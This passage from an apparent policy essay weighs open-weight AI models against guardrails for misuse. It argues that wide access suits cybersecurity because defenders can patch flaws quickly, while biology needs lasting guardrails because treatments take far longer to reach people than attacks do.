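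He also wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models. He accepts that this would help some attackers, but thinks the greater danger is having models under the Chinese government's indirect control run commands on much of the world's infrastructure. He gives no estimate of either risk. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* supports openness because open models give ordinary defenders the same class of abilities that attackers can get. Fasano and colleagues agree that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, even though they think its weak safeguards significantly increase what attackers can do. Ament and colleagues decline to say which side open-weight models favour overall.

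In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects attackers to use unprotected models to find unknown flaws without anyone watching and to run long frauds with little human supervision. He concludes that the debate should move beyond denying attackers access to frontier models. That follows only for abilities that open-weight models already have.

Saxe and Uren both treat the spread of dangerous abilities as unstoppable. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published on 15 October 2026, puts more weight on people's choices. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone wrong and work out what led to it. The paper examines how particular mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. Its two hypothetical scenarios can show how an attack might happen,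 but not how likely it is.

This approach catches cases that marginal risk can miss, where a developer, a download site and a government each decide that its own contribution is too small to matter, although the attack needed all three. The paper also makes nine predictions that events could prove wrong. The argument over Mythos would have been easier to settle if both sides had done the same in April, for instance by agreeing on how much damage would count as a disaster.

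### Why the answer differs in biology

Attackers and defenders in computer security use much the same models, and a defender who finds a flaw can often repair it for every user at once. If both sides get a better model on the same day, defenders may still benefit more over time. Wide access is therefore a reasonable policy for many cyber tasks, and guardrails on those tasks mostly give defenders more time.

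Biology has no equivalent of a software update. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) notes that the same models could speed up the discovery of medical treatments and make it easier to create known or new biological threats. But a treatment must be tested and manufactured before it protects anyone, which usually takes far longer than the few months by which open-weight models trail frontier ones. Giving attackers and defenders the same model at the same time could therefore leave attackers ahead for a long time. It also makes the months of delay that guardrails provide harder for defenders to use.

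Waiting for evidence is more dangerous in biology too. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* distinguishes harms that society can respond to as they appear from harms where waiting would be folly. It puts criminal hacking in the first group, because hundreds of people already get hacked every day and companies can adapt to losses, and a takeover by superintelligent AI in the second. An engineered pandemic is more like the takeover, because the first clear evidence might be an outbreak that is already spreading.

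A lack of incidents would not show that biological guardrails are unnecessary. If one group a year tried to cause a pandemic and guardrails lowered its chance of success by seven percentage points, they would prevent about one pandemic every 14 years. Nobody could detect that effect in a few years of data, but preventing one pandemic could save more lives than preventing thousands of ordinary hacks. The guardrails would lose this benefit if an open-weight model became good enough for the task. Nobody has measured how close open-weight models are to that point, so a provider that removed its biology guardrails because other models lack them would be guessing that they no longer prevent anything.
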